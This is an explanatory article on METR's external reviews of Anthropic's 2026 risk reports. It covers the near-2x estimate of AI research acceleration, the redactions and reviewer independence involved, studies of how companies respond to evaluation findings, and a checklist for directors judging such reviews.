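An outsider could have found one mismatch without special access. In the section METR reviewed, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was "not at (or very close to)" full automation of research. In the table at the front of the Anthropic report, it wrote "far from" instead. A model can be not very close to full automation without being far from it, so a director who read only the table would have thought she had more time before a model reached that point.

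The review also came late. By May, Anthropic had a more capable model, Mythos Preview, which neither the February report nor METR's review covered.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

By August the argument had moved from full automation to the speed of AI progress. Anthropic's research threshold covers a doubling in the rate of progress, which the policy defines as making two years of progress, at the earlier pace, in one year. Zinner explains that automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the policy distinguishes a doubling in the rate of progress from a doubling in how much each researcher gets done.

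In the public version of the August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The press repeated this accurately. For example, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) told investors that the company did not yet believe its work was moving twice as fast.

METR also read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the difference METR found. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

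Both phrases accurately describe 1.97. But if the estimate were just over 1.5% too low, the true figure would be above 2, and nobody can measure the speed of research that precisely. METR therefore thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold on July 15, the last day the report covered. It still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from those models was low, since the threshold is meant to give early warning of danger.

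Anthropic's public wording was probably its honest best guess. According to Zinner, most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July. The wording matched that view but left out how close the call was.

That would be enough to change some readers' decisions. Suppose a legislator would hold a hearing if she thought there was at least a 25% chance that Anthropic had crossed its own threshold. She reads "Not yet by a factor of 2" as a no and doesn't hold one. If she had read the private wording, she might have put the chance at 35% and held the hearing. Anthropic could have told her what she needed to know in two sentences: "Our indicators put the speed-up at just under 2. That is more likely too high than too low, but we may already have crossed our threshold of 2."

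The phrase probably misled Anthropic's trustees less, because they receive the risk report directly. Mowshowitz noted in August that the trustees had not used their power to request an external review, and thought they should at least request one next time.

### METR's own estimate

METR also made its own measurement. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff worked with internal data from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time people and 15 interviews.

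METR used AECI, Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, for part of the work. It found that scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's threshold of 2 is well inside that interval.

The interval is too narrow to give to a board on its own, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how hard the benchmark tasks are relative to one another, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

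Most of the METR team concluded, from this and other evidence, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. "About twice as fast, but possibly anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times" is better wording for a summary, because it reflects the team's whole judgement and not just the noise in the scores.

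The 1.9 also includes improvements that had nothing to do with AI, such as hiring. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. Applied to the benchmark figure, that share would attribute about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 to AI (0.8 × 0.9). This split is much less certain than the total, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on it.

A factor of 2 may sound modest to a director, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why it isn't. Better models come from more computing power as well as better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old pace, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two count equally,

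speed of finding methods = √(labour × computing power for experiments).

To double or triple that speed with the same computing power, AI has to multiply the researchers' labour by 4 (2²) or 9 (3²). In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff said their best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence, for much the same reasons it distrusted the February survey.

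Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. She thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Her view may not contradict her colleagues', since she was writing in November and most of them leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed it by July.

In August, Anthropic was described as "not yet" at 2, although the private figure was already 1.97. AP (2026) then reported on November 5 that the company was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Much of the apparent change came from the wording, but readers who hadn't seen the private figure could easily conclude that the company's research had sped up sharply. The two figures also measure somewhat different things.

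Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, partly because of what it expected from future models. Zinner compared the three versions of the filing. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2, it added that this had already happened. On November 10, it also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them.

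### What METR could not publish

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes forecasts of future models' scores and, according to Cotra, METR's reasons for believing that AI caused most of the recent acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds to this list an analysis of what might slow progress down.

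Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because if the danger is that AI progress gets too fast, publishing how one company sped up its research could make the danger worse. It is also convenient for Anthropic, because the same details are worth a lot of money. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the information was commercially sensitive and that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

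METR couldn't reveal the evidence, but it had the right to say that Anthropic had removed something and whether its findings depended on the removed material. It did so at the top of the assessment, and further down it included a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing their contents. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", as Brinsa quotes it.

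A statement like this changes how a reader should use the result. A minister who considers only the published analysis has a range of 1.1 to 2.9. If she accepts "about 2", she should know that she is mostly trusting METR, though that may be sensible.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's 2026 risk reports show that "no redactions" is not always reassuring. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight.

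| METR's work | What METR saw | Anthropic's control | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research (May) | The report, the survey questions and other internal material | Could redact or block the review | None |
| Misalignment (October) | The internal risk report only | Could redact or block the review | None |
| Acceleration (November) | Extensive internal data and interviews | Could redact non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence |

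METR saw far more for the assessment with the heaviest redactions than for the October review, which had none, because a reviewer who sees little confidential information has little to redact. But good access does not always lead to heavy redaction. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that the companies had withheld nothing else important to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise. In 2025, METR also compared the redacted and unredacted versions of an Anthropic report and judged the redactions justified, which gave readers of the redacted version a second opinion on whether the secrecy was necessary.

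Companies could often redact less. Anthropic might have allowed METR to write, for example, that seven of nine withheld indicators showed a speed-up of more than 2, without naming the indicators. It could also promise to publish the details after a year, when competitors would learn less from them. Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as necessary for getting the assessment, but wants Congress to see the full version. The full version would help lawmakers more than any improvement in the public summary, as long as somebody helped them read it.

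### Who benefits from which conclusion

Anthropic wrote the August report and chose the phrase. It would have had to act if a threshold had been crossed, which gave it a reason to prefer "not yet". But in the autumn it was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might like to hear that AI is speeding up the company's research. A reader who knows only that Anthropic has a stake therefore can't work out the direction of any bias. The 16 people in the February survey also had a stake, as employees of the company whose model they were judging.

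Reviewers have interests of their own. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for the acceleration assessment. It did accept free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data, according to Bot Mutiny.

Outside reviewers can do without money more easily than without access. Like AISI, METR depends on developers' goodwill for access and might soften a criticism to keep it. During the acceleration assessment, Anthropic could decline individual requests for information, and METR could do little more than mention the refusal.

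METR's published work on automated research shows little sign of softening. METR called the February evidence inadequate and contradicted the impression Anthropic gave in August. But readers see only the reviews that are published, and Anthropic could have blocked the May review. It had allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so people would at least have noticed if nothing appeared. This safeguard is worth copying because it takes little effort.

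The terms have since improved. In October Anthropic began giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, says the team has six people and that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analyses.

A reviewer may also be biased towards alarming findings. METR exists to study dangerous AI, and people pay more attention to it when it finds danger. In this case, Mowshowitz noted that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, so the researchers were at least not confirming what they already believed.

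### What companies do with outside findings

A careful review is of limited use if the company ignores it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Casper, Singh and colleagues, covers 449 evaluation reports that governments, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. It identifies 1,120 findings, including 211 adverse ones about an identifiable model or developer that might point to a real safety hazard. Of those 211, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk.

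They found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of the 179 (86%). To count, a response had to be a concrete measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and the company had to credit the finding publicly.

The study shows that the public can confirm a company's response in only 25 of 179 cases. That doesn't support a headline like "AI companies ignore 86% of safety warnings", because a company might fix a problem quietly, or fix it openly without mentioning who found it. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the other 154 cases, the share with some response would be 102 of 179, or 57%. A board or legislator relying on public documents can't confirm any more responses than the public can.

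METR's own work shows how hard it is to trace a reviewer's influence. In May it recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators of AI progress, and in August Anthropic's case relied partly on them. But Anthropic had already shown METR some of its internal monitoring in the spring, so it may have planned to use them anyway. The November 10 announcement came five days after METR's assessment, but Anthropic had warned on November 2 that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. Anthropic may also have known what METR was going to publish.

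The clearest effect was small. METR found the missing survey answer and expected Anthropic to correct the text. Such a correction wouldn't count as a response in the Belfer study because it doesn't make any model safer, but it does give readers a more accurate report.

Governments did little more with the findings than companies did. Casper and colleagues documented some policy use of 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action. They recommend formal procedures for responding to findings and checking fixes, like those in food safety or aviation.

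A board can require a written answer to each finding now, without waiting for a law. For the February survey, the entry could read: "Finding: the lowest answer is 'below 50%'. Response: we will add 'below 1%' to the next survey. Owner: head of evaluations. Check: METR will look at the new form in August." If the company disagrees with a finding, it can explain why in writing, and the directors can judge the reason.

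### What a reviewer should disclose

Readers need some facts about the review itself before they can judge it. In *Audit Cards* (2025), Staufer, Yang and colleagues propose that evaluators publish these facts in a standard form with six headings. They found that most existing evaluation reports left out important context, such as conflicts of interest and how much access the evaluators had. Casper worked on both this paper and the Belfer study, so the two are not independent support for more disclosure.

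METR's acceleration assessment would look roughly like this under the six headings:

| Heading | METR's acceleration assessment |
|---|---|
| Who the reviewers are | Staff of a nonprofit, unpaid by Anthropic but with free use of its models |
| Scope | How fast Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks by October 2026, and how much AI contributed |
| Method | Trends in benchmark scores, internal data and about 15 interviews |
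| Access | Scores of unreleased models, but not the models themselves; Anthropic could decline requests |
| Integrity of the process | METR controlled the methods and conclusions; Anthropic could redact |
| Review by others | Outsiders can check the public analysis, but not most of the strongest evidence |

The statement of scope is the easiest part to leave out of a summary. AP's one-sentence summary didn't mention that the estimate covers tasks with a result that someone can grade, not work that needs judgement.

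Calling such a review an "audit" can also mislead a director. Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with detailed standards known in advance. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could verify. METR had to decide for itself what counted as adequate evidence, and another competent reviewer might have chosen a different standard. "METR reviewed this section and agreed with the rating" is safer wording than "METR audited it".

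### A checklist for judging a review

A director or official who receives an outside review can ask the following questions. Answering them takes about an hour with the review and the company's summary side by side.

1. **Did the reviewer agree with the conclusion, the evidence or both?** In May, METR accepted the first and rejected the second.
2. **Which models and dates does the review cover?** METR's November review was about models as of July 15, almost four months earlier.
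3. **What did the reviewer see that the public can't?** A reviewer who read only the published report can find faulty reasoning, but not a missing survey answer or a private figure of 1.97.
4. **What did the company remove, and did it matter?** Look for a statement from the reviewer. If there isn't one, ask whether she was free to make one.
5. **Could the company have blocked publication?** If so, find out whether it has blocked any other reviews.
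6. **What does the reviewer stand to lose?** Consider future access and free services as well as fees.
7. **How would the reviewer word the sentence nearest the threshold?** Ask her to write it without looking at the company's version, then compare the two.
8. **What did the company do about the previous review?** Ask for the written answers, and for the name of someone outside the company who has checked that the changes took place.
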